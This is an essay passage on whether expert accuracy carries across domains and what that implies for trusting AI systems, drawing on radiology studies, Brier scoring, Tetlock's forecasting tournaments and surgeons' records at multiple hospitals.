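# Does Expert Accuracy Carry Across Fields? Human Expertise as a Guide to Trusting AI Systems

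## What domain-bound expertise means and how the comparison with AI is made

Domain-bound expertise is skill that makes a person more accurate in the field where they learned it, but little or no more accurate elsewhere. Psychologists have looked for it in groups such as chess players, physicians, weather forecasters and political analysts. Some people now apply the idea to artificial intelligence. They argue that because people who are accurate in one field are often no better than others in the next, an AI system's record in old fields is a poor reason to trust it in a new one. Whether this argument holds depends on what the human studies found and on whether AI systems gain and lose accuracy in a similar way.

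People and software both read X-rays, so the two can be compared on the same task. In many emergency departments, the emergency physician reads the films at night and a radiologist checks them the next morning. Tranovich, Gooch and Dougherty (2019), in *Radiograph Interpretation Discrepancies in a Community Hospital Emergency Department*, counted how often the two agreed over three years and 16,111 readings at one hospital in West Virginia. They agreed on 94.1% of films of adults but 70.8% of films of children aged six and under. These children accounted for only 1.5% of the films, so the physicians had little practice with them, and most of what they missed was infiltrates, cloudy patches in the lung that can mean pneumonia.

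Full training in radiology may not be enough to read children's scans reliably either. In *On-call or not on-call, what difference does it make in paediatric radiology?* (Klein, Offiah and colleagues, 2025), seven European specialists in children's radiology reviewed reports on 464 examinations from nights and weekends. They disputed 45 of the 123 reports by general radiologists, 49 of the 282 by radiologists still in training, and none of the 59 by paediatric radiologists. Oddly, the trainees did better than the general radiologists. The reviewers could see who had written each report, which may have led them to favour their fellow specialists.

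Shin, Son and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*, tested a commercial AI program for adult chest X-rays on 2,273 films of patients aged 18 and under. The program was right on 89.5% of films, not counting enlarged hearts, which were excluded because the standard for them differs in small children. Children aged two and under accounted for 81.5% of its wrong diagnoses. Without them, accuracy rose to 96.9%, close to the 97–99% the vendor reports for adults; for those youngest children alone, it works out to about 75%. The program marked one four-month-old girl's healthy thymus, a gland that is large in infants, as disease with an abnormality score of 88%, compared with 91% for a real pneumonia in another child.

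External validation means testing a system on data from a place or population other than the one its makers built it on. In this test, a single radiologist who could see the program's output supplied the correct answers, so the exact figures deserve some caution. A drop in performance is common, though. Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, found 20 studies that tested adult imaging software on children. All but two reported a drop, although some of the studies shared patients.

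### Expertise as measured performance

Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, define expertise as domain-specific knowledge that comes from experience or training and leads to superior, reproducible performance. They require performance because a person can reason fluently and consistently within a system that has no connection with events, as an astrologer does. They require it to be reproducible because anyone can do well on a small sample by luck. On this definition, the evidence of expertise is a track record of scored judgments.

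Credentials and reputation are weaker evidence. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, ran six workshops with 123 specialists in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields. Participants rated how well they expected themselves and one another to do, then answered factual questions from their own field. Ratings tended to rise with years of experience and, less consistently, with publications and qualifications. Self-ratings also matched colleagues' ratings, even in groups where most people knew each other only from introductions of about a minute.

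Standing did not clearly predict accuracy. The correlations between a person's standing and the size of their errors ran from −0.47 to 0.22, with negative values meaning that higher standing went with smaller errors, and none was statistically significant. With only 13 to 25 people in a workshop and five to ten questions each, the study could easily have missed a modest relation, and nine of the twelve correlations were negative. Standing looks like a weak guide here, though perhaps not a worthless one. Mark Burgman later told the Cambridge Blog that the only guide is "the person's prior performance on similar questions", but this leaves open which questions are similar enough.

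### Domains, transfer and the problem of the edge

A domain is a set of tasks that share the regularities a judge must learn. It is often narrower than a profession or an academic field. Larrick and Feiler give the example of financial analysts, who can become good at valuing a company's stock today because many cues bear on its worth. But changes in the price are close to random, so no one stays good at predicting them for long. Having real skill in some tasks of a profession and none in others is called fractionated expertise.

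Transfer is the effect of a skill learned in one task on performance in another. It is near if the tasks are similar, far if they are not, and negative if the old skill makes performance worse. Skill may not transfer even between tasks that seem similar. The National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000) describes a student who learned, through extensive practice, to recall long strings of digits but could still recall only about seven letters. One of the chest X-rays is a likely example of negative transfer. The program reported an enlarged heart in a three-month-old boy whose heart took up half the width of his chest, which is too large by the usual adult standard but normal in a small infant.

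It is hard to say where one domain stops and the next begins. In Shin and colleagues' films, the program caught 98.5% of cases of pneumothorax, air that has leaked into the space around the lung, but only 63.9% of cases of consolidation, lung tissue filled with fluid. The patients came from the same group of children, so the program's skill with adults carried over for one finding and much less for the other. Age doesn't mark a clear boundary either. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* reports acceptable accuracy for the same company's software in children overall, with better results at ages 7–14 than at 2–6.

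Job titles also don't reliably mark the boundary of expertise. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* includes a comparison of chest radiologists with radiologists from other specialities on 485,661 chest films. The two groups had the same overall rate of wrong diagnoses, although the radiologists from other specialities made more of the seemingly obvious mistakes. According to the review, the comparison has several possible biases.

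Tasks can differ in many ways at once. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci sort studies of transfer along nine dimensions. Three concern what transfers: the kind of skill, the measure of performance and the demands on memory. The other six concern the context, such as the field of knowledge, the physical setting and the time that has passed. Barnett and Ceci conclude that it is misguided to give a single estimate of how much far transfer occurs, and that the evidence for transfer is substantial under some conditions and missing for others.

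The claim that expertise is domain-bound can also become circular. If researchers draw a domain's boundary only after seeing where the skill fails, all expertise is domain-bound by definition and no result could count against the claim. A fair test requires setting the boundary beforehand, for instance by patient age or subject matter, and then measuring accuracy on both sides.

### Scoring a judgment

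Many of the relevant studies ask for probabilities, which can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Larrick and Feiler cite weather forecasters as the standard example of good calibration. When forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. In many other kinds of judgment, people who say they are 90% confident are typically right about 70% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

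The Brier score reflects both. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose that events of some kind happen 70% of the time. A forecaster who always says 90% misses by 0.1 in seven cases out of ten and by 0.9 in the other three:

0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25

A forecaster who always says 70% gets

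0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

and one who always says 50% misses by 0.5 every time, which again gives 0.25. In this case overconfidence of twenty points costs exactly as much as a shrug. More generally, if the events happen with frequency q and the forecaster always says p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The second term is the penalty for poor calibration, and it disappears only when p equals q.

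The forecaster who always says 70% is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. A colleague who could sort the same events into two equal groups and correctly gave 95% for one and 45% for the other would score about 0.15.

Glenn Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to state anything but what they believed. The version in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) adds the gaps for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the figures above. In his example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42, while the actual forecasts, which separated the wet occasions from the dry ones fairly well, scored 0.19.

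The term q(1 − q) affects any comparison across fields. Where events happen 95% of the time, a person who knows only that base rate scores under 0.05. A better Brier score in one domain than in another may therefore reflect easier questions, so a fair comparison needs a baseline for each domain.

### How people and language models learn from feedback

Larrick and Feiler attribute weather forecasters' accuracy to two features of their work. One is task validity, which is how reliably the available cues predict outcomes. Air pressure and wind patterns help predict rain, but no cue helps predict the toss of a fair coin. The other is feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment kind if feedback teaches the right lesson, and wicked if feedback is missing, delayed or misleading. A weather forecaster learns within a day whether it rained, whereas a hiring manager never finds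 out how the rejected candidates would have done. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein's *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) likewise ties the quality of an intuitive judgment to a predictable environment and a chance to learn its regularities.

A language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, is a program with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It learns in stages, and developers first train it to predict text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. Repeating this over a vast collection of writing gives the model some familiarity with almost every subject people write about. The feedback at this stage is immediate and exact, but it is based on what people wrote, which is not always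 true.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a query, a procedure scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. *RubricArmor* (2026), a paper on automatic scoring criteria, writes the score as s(x, y) for a query x and an answer y. Training aims to maximize the average score over the training queries and the model's answers to them. The method does not specify where the score comes from.

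In verifiable-reward training, the reward comes from an automatic check, such as a software test or a comparison with a known answer. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), this kind of training often concentrates on mathematics and coding, where a program can do the checking. For most other requests, developers have people compare answers and train a second model to predict which ones they prefer. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that reward models based on preferences apply broadly but can be opaque, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need outcomes that a machine can check.

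A newer method uses a rubric, a list of requirements that another model marks as met or not met. In the simplest version, the score is the share of requirements met, so an answer that meets six out of eight gets 0.75. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small experiment using a few hundred prompts with about seven requirements each. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined. A higher score means that the judging model marked more requirements as met, but whether the answers were better depends on the rubric and the judge.

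### The analogy in four claims

With these terms in place, the argument from human experts to AI systems comes down to four claims.

1. Human accuracy is often limited to the domain where the person learned it.
2. The reason is that skill consists of regularities learned from feedback.
3. AI skill also comes from feedback, which is good in some domains and poor in others.
4. So a record in one domain gives little ground for trust in another.

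Comparing people's scores across domains can test whether human accuracy is domain-bound. The claim gains support if people with a proven record in one domain do no better in a second than people without one, the sort of comparison Philip Tetlock made with political experts. It is weakened if people who rank high in one domain tend to rank high in the next. A fall in accuracy alone is weak evidence, because the new questions may be harder for everyone. Tranovich and colleagues did not test laypeople or paediatric radiologists on the films of small children, so we cannot tell from their figures how much of the physicians' advantage survived.

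If experts are accurate because they have learned the regularities of their domain, accuracy should follow the quality of feedback, even among people with the same training and intelligence. Skill should also vanish if an experimenter removes only the familiar patterns from a task. The rival explanation is general ability. Larrick and Feiler cite evidence that people with higher intelligence test scores are less prone to overconfidence and to hindsight bias, the belief after an event that one knew it all along. Such a trait could carry over to any domain, and the more of an expert's accuracy it explains, the weaker the claim that expertise is domain-bound.

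AI training methods already show that feedback is uneven across fields, but whether skill is uneven in the same places is an open question. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 news summary of an international scientific review, lists mathematics, programming and the natural sciences among the areas of greatest progress. It also describes performance as uneven and unreliable overall, with failures at simple tasks such as counting objects. The rapid progress in mathematics and programming fits the claim that skill follows feedback, though developers may simply have put more effort into those areas. Gains on medical or legal questions after training on mathematics and code alone would count against the claim. So would evidence that the first stage of training, which uses text from almost every field and is broader than any human expert's education, already supplies most of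 the regularities a new field requires.

The conclusion about trust could fail for AI systems even if everything said about people is correct, so it needs its own test. The direct method is to score many systems in two domains and measure how well results in one predict results in the other. A strong correlation would be a reason to expect the better system in the old domain to be the better one in the new. It would not show whether either system is accurate enough for a hospital to use in the new domain, which depends on the level of accuracy and the consequences of mistakes. A weak correlation would not be evidence that a particular system fails in the new domain. Shin and colleagues tested the adult program on children and found that, with enlarged hearts excluded, it was nearly as accurate in those over two as the vendor claims it is in adults.

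## Forecasting tournaments of political experts, generalists and AI systems

Over about two decades, starting in the mid-1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock scored political experts' forecasts on questions inside and outside their specialty. His book *Expert Political Judgment*, first published in 2005, is best known for comparing experts to a chimpanzee throwing darts. It also reports two findings that people often confuse. Specialists gained little accuracy from forecasting inside their specialty, but the individuals who did well inside it also seem to have done well outside it, which suggests a skill that carries across fields.

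### How Tetlock scored the experts

Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014). The experts were anonymous volunteers whose work involved some forecasting, such as economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists (Gardner and Tetlock, *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, 2011). Most had a doctorate, and they averaged 12 years of experience in their field, according to Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*.

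A typical question offered three outcomes. One might ask whether a government would lose, keep or gain strength at the next election. Another asked whether a country's economy would grow by less than 1.75%, by 1.75% to 3.25%, or by more. The expert divided ten points among the three outcomes, each worth a 10% chance. Most questions were about outcomes one, three or five years ahead. The Journal of Accountancy gives a much larger total of 82,361 questions. That is roughly three times the number of predictions, so it probably counts each prediction's three probabilities separately.

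Tetlock scored the answers on calibration and discrimination, and compared the experts with several benchmarks. He used "dilettantes" to mean experts forecasting outside their own specialty, such as an expert on one region answering questions about another. Berkeley undergraduates represented people with little knowledge of the subject. The "chimp" was a rule that gives every outcome the same probability. He also used statistical models, from simple rules that extend the recent trend to more elaborate ones that predict a quantity from its own past values and those of related quantities.

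The chimp is harder to beat than it sounds. In Brier's original version of his score, which counts every outcome, a rule that gives each of three outcomes one chance in three always scores

(2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 0.67

An expert who gives 80% to one outcome and 10% to each of the others scores 0.06 if the favoured outcome happens and 1.46 if it doesn't. The expert beats the chimp on average only if the favoured outcome happens at least 57% of the time. If it happens half the time, the expert is right well above the one time in three expected from guessing, but averages 0.76 and loses to the chimp. With forecasts of 50%, 25% and 25%, the same expert would average 0.625 and win. A forecaster can therefore know a good deal and still lose to equal odds through overconfidence.

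### Specialists and dilettantes

The experts did far better than the undergraduates, whose performance Collins calls woeful, but only narrowly beat the chimp. On average they did slightly worse than the simple rules that predict more of the same, and the best statistical models beat every group of people. In the comparison most relevant to domain-bound expertise, specialists and dilettantes did about equally well.

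Overconfidence was part of the problem. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when the experts were 90% confident of something, it happened about 70% of the time. According to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, people also underestimated the probability that things would stay as they were, and specialists underestimated it more than dilettantes did.

One of Tetlock's exercises suggests why. He asked some participants to imagine in detail how various futures might come about, and this made those futures seem more likely. The effect was larger for specialists than for dilettantes, and larger for scenarios of change. A specialist can think of many ways in which a government might fall, and each one makes a fall seem more likely. Detailed knowledge can therefore make a forecast less accurate, even if all of it is correct.

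The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita gave a different explanation in a reply to Gardner and Tetlock. He argued that experts know many facts but have no reliable method for drawing conclusions from them. He asks area specialists only for facts, such as who wants to influence a decision and how much power they have, and uses a game theory model to make the forecast. He puts the accuracy of such methods at about 90%. Tetlock replied that the model should have to beat the average forecast of those same specialists, because an average often beats 80% or more of the people who contribute to it. Both think specialists have information worth collecting, so their dispute is over how much the model adds.

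Knowledge appears to help despite the tie, because the undergraduates did much worse. Gardner and Tetlock believe that the benefit levels off early, at around the level of an attentive reader of a good newspaper or magazine, and that doctorates and professorships add close to zero beyond that. If so, these experts' domain may be politics in general, and an expert on one region who answers questions about another may still be inside it. On this reading, the specialists' skill carried over because most of it wasn't specialized. However, the undergraduates may have differed from the experts in age, education and effort, so their poor scores don't show how much of the difference came from political knowledge.

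### Were the questions too hard?

In Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock*, the economist Bryan Caplan objects that Tetlock left out questions experts would consider dumb, which are often the ones on which a field has reached a firm consensus. Caplan concludes that experts are overconfident about controversial questions, but that Tetlock's results don't undermine their core findings. He worries that cranks will cite Tetlock's book as evidence that economists know no more about trade than anyone else.

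The objection works well against the claim that experts barely beat chance. A few questions with obvious answers would have raised the experts' scores, while assigning equal odds to every answer would have scored badly on those questions. Collins adds that the fixed answer choices helped the equal-odds baseline by excluding absurd forecasts, such as economic growth of a million per cent. He also thinks that discussions of the book give too little attention to the undergraduates. But he doesn't excuse the experts entirely, because simple extrapolation rules scored better on the same hard questions.

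Caplan's point is a weaker objection to the tie between specialists and dilettantes, because hard questions are hard for both. It could still matter, since specialists can only outperform dilettantes on questions whose answers are neither obvious nor impossible to foresee.

Tetlock himself now warns against the popular reading of his book. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), he and his co-authors write that the project did find specialists struggling to outperform "trespassers from other fields". But they deny that it showed experts to be no better than chimps, and say that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did. In Effective Altruism's *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, he says that subject experts know less than they think on some kinds of question and have trouble beating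 very simple rules on others, but he rejects the idea that they are useless.

### A skill that travels with the person

Specialists can have no advantage on average even if some people are consistently better forecasters than others. Suppose that Anna scores 0.18 on questions in her specialty and 0.19 on questions outside it, while Ben scores 0.26 and 0.25, where lower scores are better. Their average is 0.22 both inside and outside their specialties, but anyone who knew their scores inside their specialties could have picked Anna as the better forecaster outside them.

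Something like this seems to have happened in Tetlock's study. LeCompte reports that individuals who did better than others on short-term forecasts also did better on long-term forecasts and on forecasts outside their area of expertise. He doesn't say how strong the relation was, so this is weak evidence. If the relation holds, the study is poor support for the argument from human experts to AI systems, which depends on accuracy in one field being a poor guide to accuracy in the next. In this case, a record of scored forecasts was a better guide to accuracy than credentials in a subject, which were of little use.

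However, the fields were close together. Even outside their specialty, the experts answered questions about politics and economics, in the same format and with the same scoring. Someone who avoids extreme probabilities and remembers that governments usually survive will do well on most such questions, whatever the country. This skill may not help with a very different task, such as reading an X-ray.

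### Foxes and hedgehogs

Tetlock found that forecasters' style of thinking best predicted their accuracy, while their political ideology, qualifications and access to classified information made little difference. He described two styles, hedgehog and fox, using names borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs apply one big theory to many subjects and tend to call events certain or impossible. Foxes know many small things, draw on several approaches and use words like "however" more often. These are the ends of a scale, and most people fall between them.

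Foxes scored better than hedgehogs on both calibration and discrimination. According to Gardner and Tetlock, the hedgehogs as a group would have clearly lost to the chimp, whereas the foxes would have beaten it and sometimes the extrapolation rules too. The foxes' lead over the hedgehogs held for short and long horizons, and among both specialists and dilettantes. The best statistical models, however, beat the foxes easily.

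Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts inside their own specialty. LeCompte gives two possible reasons. The further ahead someone projects a rigid view of the world, the more it goes wrong, and people who know more about a subject may become less flexible in thinking about it. If the second reason is right, the same knowledge could help one person and harm another, and part of the tie between specialists and dilettantes may come from averaging people helped by specialization with people hurt by it.

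The two groups also learned differently from their results. Tetlock asked experts beforehand how likely an event would be if their own view of the situation was right and how likely if a rival view was right. He used their answers to calculate how far they should change their minds once the result was known. After a wrong forecast, foxes made 59% of the required change and hedgehogs 19%. After a correct one, foxes made 60% and hedgehogs 80%. Hedgehogs often explained their misses by saying that the event had nearly happened or would happen later. A person who learns this way can gain little from decades of work in a field.

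Open-mindedness can also make forecasts less accurate. In an exercise about whether Quebec would leave Canada, participants' probabilities for the basic question added up to 1, as they should. Tetlock then divided the question into more detailed scenarios, with different election results, referendums and economic conditions. Collins reports that the probabilities for these scenarios added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among foxes. The foxes imagined every scenario so well that they gave them all too much weight. Even after they adjusted their probabilities to add up to 1, their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

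Hedgehogs also look better as a group than individually. The average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', because hedgehogs with opposite theories made opposite mistakes. The hedgehogs' average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, whereas the foxes' average beat about 70% of individual foxes.

### Forecasts that depend on a decision

Another economist, John Cochrane, defends the hedgehogs. In his reply to Gardner and Tetlock, he says that Tetlock tested the wrong kind of forecast. Economists usually ask what would happen if a government raised taxes or passed a large stimulus, and rarely try to predict whether unemployment will fall next quarter. Cochrane thinks that people who hold on to a few basic principles do better at such conditional forecasts. His example is Milton Friedman, who argued in 1968 that continued inflation would not keep unemployment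 down.

Robin Hanson, also an economist, answers in Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs* that conditional forecasts can be scored like any others. The researcher waits to see which conditions come true, scores the forecasts that depended on them and ignores the rest. The drawback is that a study needs more forecasts, five times as many if only one condition in five comes true. Hanson asks whether Cochrane would volunteer for such a study and expects that, like most academics, he would want a lot in return for taking part publicly.

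Tetlock thinks that Cochrane could be right but doubts it. Scoring would be difficult because governments seldom adopt the exact policy a forecaster had in mind, which leaves room for excuses. He has also seen no evidence that experts foresee policy changes better than economic or military events. And people tend to forecast less accurately as forecasts become more complex. They may even rate a flood caused by a collapsing dam as more likely than a flood from any cause, which is impossible. According to Gardner and Tetlock, each of Cochrane's defences had already been considered, either in the book or in a 2010 symposium held by the journal *Critical Review* for the book's fifth anniversary.

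Cochrane's objection still leaves a gap in the evidence, because a tournament about what will happen is not a good test of whether specialists are better at predicting what a policy would do.

### Nuclear weapons and borders

Some of Tetlock's questions covered much longer periods, so researchers could not score them until 2022. In 1988 and 1997 he asked people how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders through war, negotiation or secession. These changes are slow and fairly rare, which gave the forecasters a reasonable chance of predicting them well. Tetlock and colleagues counted people as experts if the topic was an important part of their professional work.

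The experts on nuclear weapons did clearly better than the others, but the experts on borders did not. The table gives each group's average Brier score over all three periods, on the scale from 0 to 1. The next column shows the score for a forecaster who knew how often such changes happened and gave that probability every time. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how much of that error the group removed.

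| Questions | Group | Brier score | Score from the base rate alone | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Experts | 0.034 | 0.078 | 56% |
| Nuclear weapons | Non-experts | 0.057 | 0.076 | 25% |
| Borders | Experts | 0.097 | 0.128 | 24% |
| Borders | Non-experts | 0.092 | 0.128 | 28% |

Even after allowing for the different base rates, the experts on nuclear weapons stand out, while the other three groups look much alike. The non-experts' small lead on borders could easily have been due to chance.

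The nuclear experts also kept their advantage over time. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), Tetlock and his co-authors measure how often a forecaster gives a higher probability to a change that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The experts scored 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at 25 years, while the non-experts fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, both groups fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

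Experts and non-experts both thought Pakistan and North Korea were more likely than Sweden to acquire nuclear weapons, but the experts separated the likely cases from the unlikely ones more sharply. They gave India, Pakistan and North Korea a 71–75% chance of acquiring them within 25 years, while the non-experts gave 51–54%. The experts gave Saudi Arabia 6% and Taiwan 1%, while the non-experts gave 14% and 7%. The political scientist Etel Solingen suggests that the non-experts relied on a general theory that any state with dangerous neighbours and enough money will want nuclear weapons. The experts also considered domestic politics and sanctions. They still gave Iran a 52% chance, slightly more than the non-experts did.

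Another political scientist, Daniel Treisman, suggests why expertise helped with forecasts about nuclear programmes but not about borders. Nuclear programmes need a few well-understood things, such as the technology and a government that thinks the bomb's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Borders change for many reasons that differ from place to place. In his view, expertise helps where events are regular enough to learn from but not so regular that everyone can see the pattern. To follow this up, Tetlock and colleagues propose an experiment that would give generalists a checklist on nuclear weapons and test whether it turned them into instant experts.

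The evidence is thin. Only 13 forecasters took part in 1988, four of them experts, and 34 in 1997, with 11 experts on nuclear weapons and nine on borders. Only three countries became declared nuclear powers, so much of the experts' advantage comes from a few cases. Tetlock and colleagues tested whether that advantage depended on luck by treating Iran, Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya as if they had also acquired nuclear weapons. The experts' lead shrank slightly but remained. The researchers still warn against broad conclusions and admit that comparing enough groups on enough topics will sometimes favour the experts by chance.

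On questions about nuclear war, a good forecasting record can depend on a single event. In 1997 the nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. No weapon was used, so the experts have the better Brier score over 10 and 25 years, 0.01 against 0.06. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the experts would have had the worse score, 0.85 against 0.73. A single run of history can't show which group had the better estimate.

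### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence services, started a much larger tournament in which five teams competed to forecast political and economic events. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, began with about 2,400 volunteers. It gave them different kinds of training, put some into groups and tried several ways of combining their forecasts. *Expert Political Judgment* had described who forecasts well, and the new project tried to find such people and improve their forecasting.

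IARPA wanted the teams to beat the plain average of a crowd of forecasters by 20% in the first year, rising to 50% in the fourth. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said his team passed the fourth-year target in the first year and every year after. He also said that the project's most accurate volunteers, whom it called superforecasters, were about as accurate 400 days ahead as ordinary volunteers were 80 days ahead. He was less hopeful about five-year questions, where earlier tournaments had shown how hard it is to do much better than chance.

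*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) reports that, before the project, the researchers were unsure whether people could develop skill in forecasting world politics at all. Tetlock later told Knowledge at Wharton that the results showed it was possible both to spot talent and to cultivate it. This fits the finding from his first study that good forecasters also did well outside their specialty, since a tournament like this covers more countries and subjects than anyone can specialize in.

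The project is also the source of a popular claim that amateurs beat professional spies by 30%. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* traces the figure to a comparison with a prediction market inside the intelligence services. The project outperformed that market by 25 or 30%, which seems to mean that its Brier score was that much lower. In a prediction market, people buy and sell bets on future events, and the price serves as a forecast. The traders in this one were professional analysts with access to classified information.

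According to the same passage, the superforecasters beat the project's own prediction market, which was open to people outside the intelligence services, by about the same margin. If both figures are right, this market and the analysts' market were about equally accurate. The analysts' secret information therefore seems to have gained them little, but ordinary volunteers did not beat them either. Only the superforecasters did, and they were a small group chosen for past accuracy, whereas no one had picked out the best analysts in the same way.

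Some of the lead may also have come from statistical adjustments. One of the project's methods gave more weight to forecasters with a better record, more expertise and a suitable psychological profile, then moved the combined forecast closer to 0 or 100%. A market run by analysts had no such adjustments, so comparing the two partly compares methods of combining forecasts.

Intelligence analysts also aren't specialists on every question in such a tournament. Someone who follows politics in East Africa may have been forecasting a European election or the value of a currency. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of whether generalists beat specialists on the specialists' own subjects.

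In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin reviewed this and other comparisons and found little firm evidence that top forecasters beat subject experts. The label "top forecaster" can be misleading. In a tournament called Foretell, a team that included Yagudin had a relative Brier score four times better than the team of official top forecasters. Leech and Yagudin write that their expectations are mixed, because common sense favours experts but Tetlock's work on political experts points the other way.

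### Later contests between specialists and generalists

In the Forecasting Collaborative, a project that Igor Grossmann and colleagues described in 2023, teams of social scientists forecast changes in American society over the coming months, on subjects such as well-being, prejudice and political polarization. On average they did no better than simple statistical models or the combined guesses of members of the public. But teams were more accurate when they had expertise in the subject they were forecasting, and when they used simpler models. The result resembles Tetlock's in that being a social scientist didn't help much, but differs in that knowing the specific subject helped somewhat.

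The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought specialists and superforecasters together to estimate threats to humanity. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about the long-term danger from artificial intelligence. The two groups had four months to discuss their reasons and were rewarded for sharing their best arguments, but neither changed the other's mind much.

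In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had organized the tournament, scored the 38 questions that had been resolved. Overall, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both had underestimated several advances in AI, the superforecasters more than the specialists. Two groups can therefore tie overall and still differ in accuracy on one subject. Tetlock would have missed such a difference if he had combined his questions about nuclear weapons and borders. The tie also doesn't settle the argument about the long-term danger, because people who are equally good at forecasting the next three years may differ a great deal over the next seventy-five.

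In these contests, specialists had little or no advantage in Tetlock's main study and on borders, a somewhat larger one in the Forecasting Collaborative, and a large one on nuclear weapons. The size of the advantage seems to depend on the subject. Treisman's explanation, based on regularity, is at least plausible, although he proposed it after the results were known.

### AI systems as forecasters

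Computer programs have done well in these tournaments from the beginning. The statistical models in Tetlock's first study beat both foxes and hedgehogs. In the interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he said that some very simple machine models can often outperform people. People expect too much change in the short term, and a program can correct for that. However, these models are narrow. One that predicts economic growth from past growth cannot be used to forecast a coup. They can also fail suddenly. Gardner and Tetlock mention the collapse of Long-Term Capital Management, an investment fund that relied on mathematical models.

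Language models can answer questions on almost any subject, which makes them more like Tetlock's human forecasters. When they are tested on past events, a correct answer may come from memory instead of foresight, because the outcome may have been in their training data. ForecastBench, a test that Ezra Karger and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids this problem by asking about future events. In its first published results, superforecasters did better than the best language model, but newer models narrowed the gap over the next year.

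According to reports from September 2026, an AI system has won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest on the forecasting website Metaculus, for the first time. A single win could be partly luck, as Larrick and Feiler's warning about small samples implies, but it is no longer safe to assume that people have a secure lead in this kind of forecasting.

It is harder to say whether AI accuracy varies by subject. Tetlock's comparison has no exact counterpart for a language model, which has no declared specialty and is trained on text about nearly everything. The nearest equivalent would be to compare its accuracy on different topics, which a total score for a whole tournament doesn't show. An AI system could win by forecasting very well on a few subjects, in which case its record would be a poor guide to its accuracy in a new field. It could also win by avoiding the human tendency to predict too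 much change, which would help with almost every subject. Its record would then be a fairly good guide to a new field, as long as things in that field usually stay the same.

Raw scores for each subject wouldn't be enough either, because base rates differ. A better measure is the share of the base-rate error that a system removes in each subject, compared with the share removed by specialists and generalists who answered the same questions. If Treisman is right, the system should do best where events follow regular patterns and be less accurate on questions about borders, much as people are.

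## Working records of surgeons, analysts, physicians and clinical AI in new settings

Little depended on whether Tetlock's experts were right, but hospitals and investment banks keep records of work with far more at stake. Some of these records cover the same person in more than one place. Usually the task stays the same and only the setting changes, so researchers can use the records to test whether skill is specific to a setting within a domain. If the outcome of an operation depended only on the surgeon's skill, a surgeon would perform the same operation equally well in any hospital.

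### Heart surgeons at more than one hospital

In the 1990s, most heart surgeons in Pennsylvania worked under contract with hospitals, and about 30% operated at two or more hospitals in a typical three-month period. *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2006) used this overlap to compare the same surgeon's results at different hospitals at about the same time. Recent practice at a hospital was associated with lower patient mortality there, while practice at other hospitals made no clear difference.

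An earlier version, *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* (2003), covers every coronary bypass operation in the state in 1994 and 1995. In this operation, the surgeon grafts a piece of blood vessel around a blockage in a heart artery. Over the two years, 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals performed more than 38,000 of these operations, and about 3% of the patients died in hospital.

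Raw death rates are unfair to surgeons who accept sicker patients. A state agency therefore estimated each patient's risk from details such as age, heart failure and kidney failure, and calculated an adjusted rate:

adjusted rate = (observed death rate ÷ expected death rate) × state average

If 4% of a surgeon's patients die where 5% would be expected, and the state average is 3%, the adjusted rate is 2.4%.

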